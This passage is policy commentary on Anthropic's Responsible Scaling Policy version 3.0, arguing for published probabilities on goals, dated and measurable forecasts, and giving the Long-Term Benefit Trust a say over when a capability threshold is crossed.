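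Public goals most often fail because they are too easy. Karnofsky acknowledges that version 3.0 doesn't force Anthropic to write a good Roadmap, and he hopes outsiders will pressure companies by comparing their documents. Published probabilities would make the comparison easier. A company that gives itself a 97% chance of meeting every goal is describing routine work. If a company gives itself a 65% chance of meeting each of ten independent goals, it has about a 1% chance of meeting them all, so if it does meet all ten, the goals were probably easier than it said.

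A forecast without a date may never be settled. In version 3.0, Anthropic also writes that it "broadly" expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks from AI. This forecast has no date and no measure of leadership, and a company could lead the industry even if every company's practices were poor. Anthropic could instead forecast that outside reviewers will rank its safeguards first among five named companies at the end of 2027, and make a separate forecast that the reviewers will judge those safeguards adequate.

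If-then commitments go wrong when only the developer can declare that the condition holds. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached its threshold for automated research, and whether it is "satisfied" enough to end the delay in pretraining. The kind of pressure Karnofsky described could affect both judgements. Anthropic handles outside reviews better, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request them since April. The company could give the Trust a similar power over the capability threshold, so that a model would count as having crossed it if either of them said so.
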